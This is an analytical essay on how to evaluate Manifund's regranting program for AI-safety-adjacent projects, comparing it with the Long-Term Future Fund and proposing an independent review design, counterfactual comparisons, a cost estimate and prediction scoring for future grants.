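How much good a professional grantmaker can do with their last $100,000 depends on how much money they have. In July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was so short of money that it put many grants that met its standard on hold. Another $100,000 would have paid for some of those, and a new regrantor might have struggled to do better. In 2026 large funders have much more to spend and too few people to spend it, so Manifund's claim is more plausible now than when the program began.

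Nobody has published a direct comparison of regrantors' grants with the LTFF's. The LTFF's committee scored its applications, so its former managers could identify the lowest-scoring grants it funded. Outsiders could then compare those with regrantors' first grants from the same year, without knowing which funder made each grant. The comparison would still miss one advantage of regranting, which is that it funds some people who would never have applied to the LTFF.

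### What a fair test would need

To judge the program as a whole, someone other than Manifund should choose which grants to examine. They should include every project that received more than, say, $50,000, and a random sample of the smaller ones. A purely random sample would not be enough, because so much depends on a few projects. If reviewers drew 50 of the 201 projects at random, they would miss Timaeus three times out of four.

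The reviewers would need to know the relevant fields and have no close ties to the regrantors or recipients, and such people may be hard to find in a small community. They could read each original proposal and decide whether they would have funded it before learning how the project turned out. This would help them separate good judgment from good luck.

Reviewers would also have to estimate what would have happened without the money. Recipients can help, but they have reason to flatter their funders. Other funders may know more. According to its Manifund page, Timaeus had already sent similar requests to SFF and Lightspeed Grants when it posted its proposal, and those funders could say how close they were to accepting. Manifund's public archive also includes unfunded proposals, so reviewers could compare what became of applicants who narrowly missed their minimum funding with what became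 of those who narrowly reached it. The two groups would not be identical, but this would be far better than having no comparison.

Parts of such a test already exist. Arepo and his partner published notes on every project they considered in the 2024 quadratic funding round, though they judged plans rather than results. SFF's evaluators rate the grants that its speculation grantmakers made earlier. Manifund has also been willing to criticize itself. In a review of its impact certificate rounds, it scored each round and gave one of them two out of ten.

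If two reviewers each spent three hours on each of 80 projects at $100 an hour, the review would cost a manageable $48,000, or about 1% of what regrantors had given by July 2026.

Manifund could make its record easier to test by asking regrantors for predictions when they recommend future grants. A regrantor might write that a project has a 30% chance of publishing a useful result within a year and a 60% chance of finding the money elsewhere. After a few hundred grants, anyone could check how often such predictions came true. Manifund grew out of a forecasting company, so it already knows how to score predictions.
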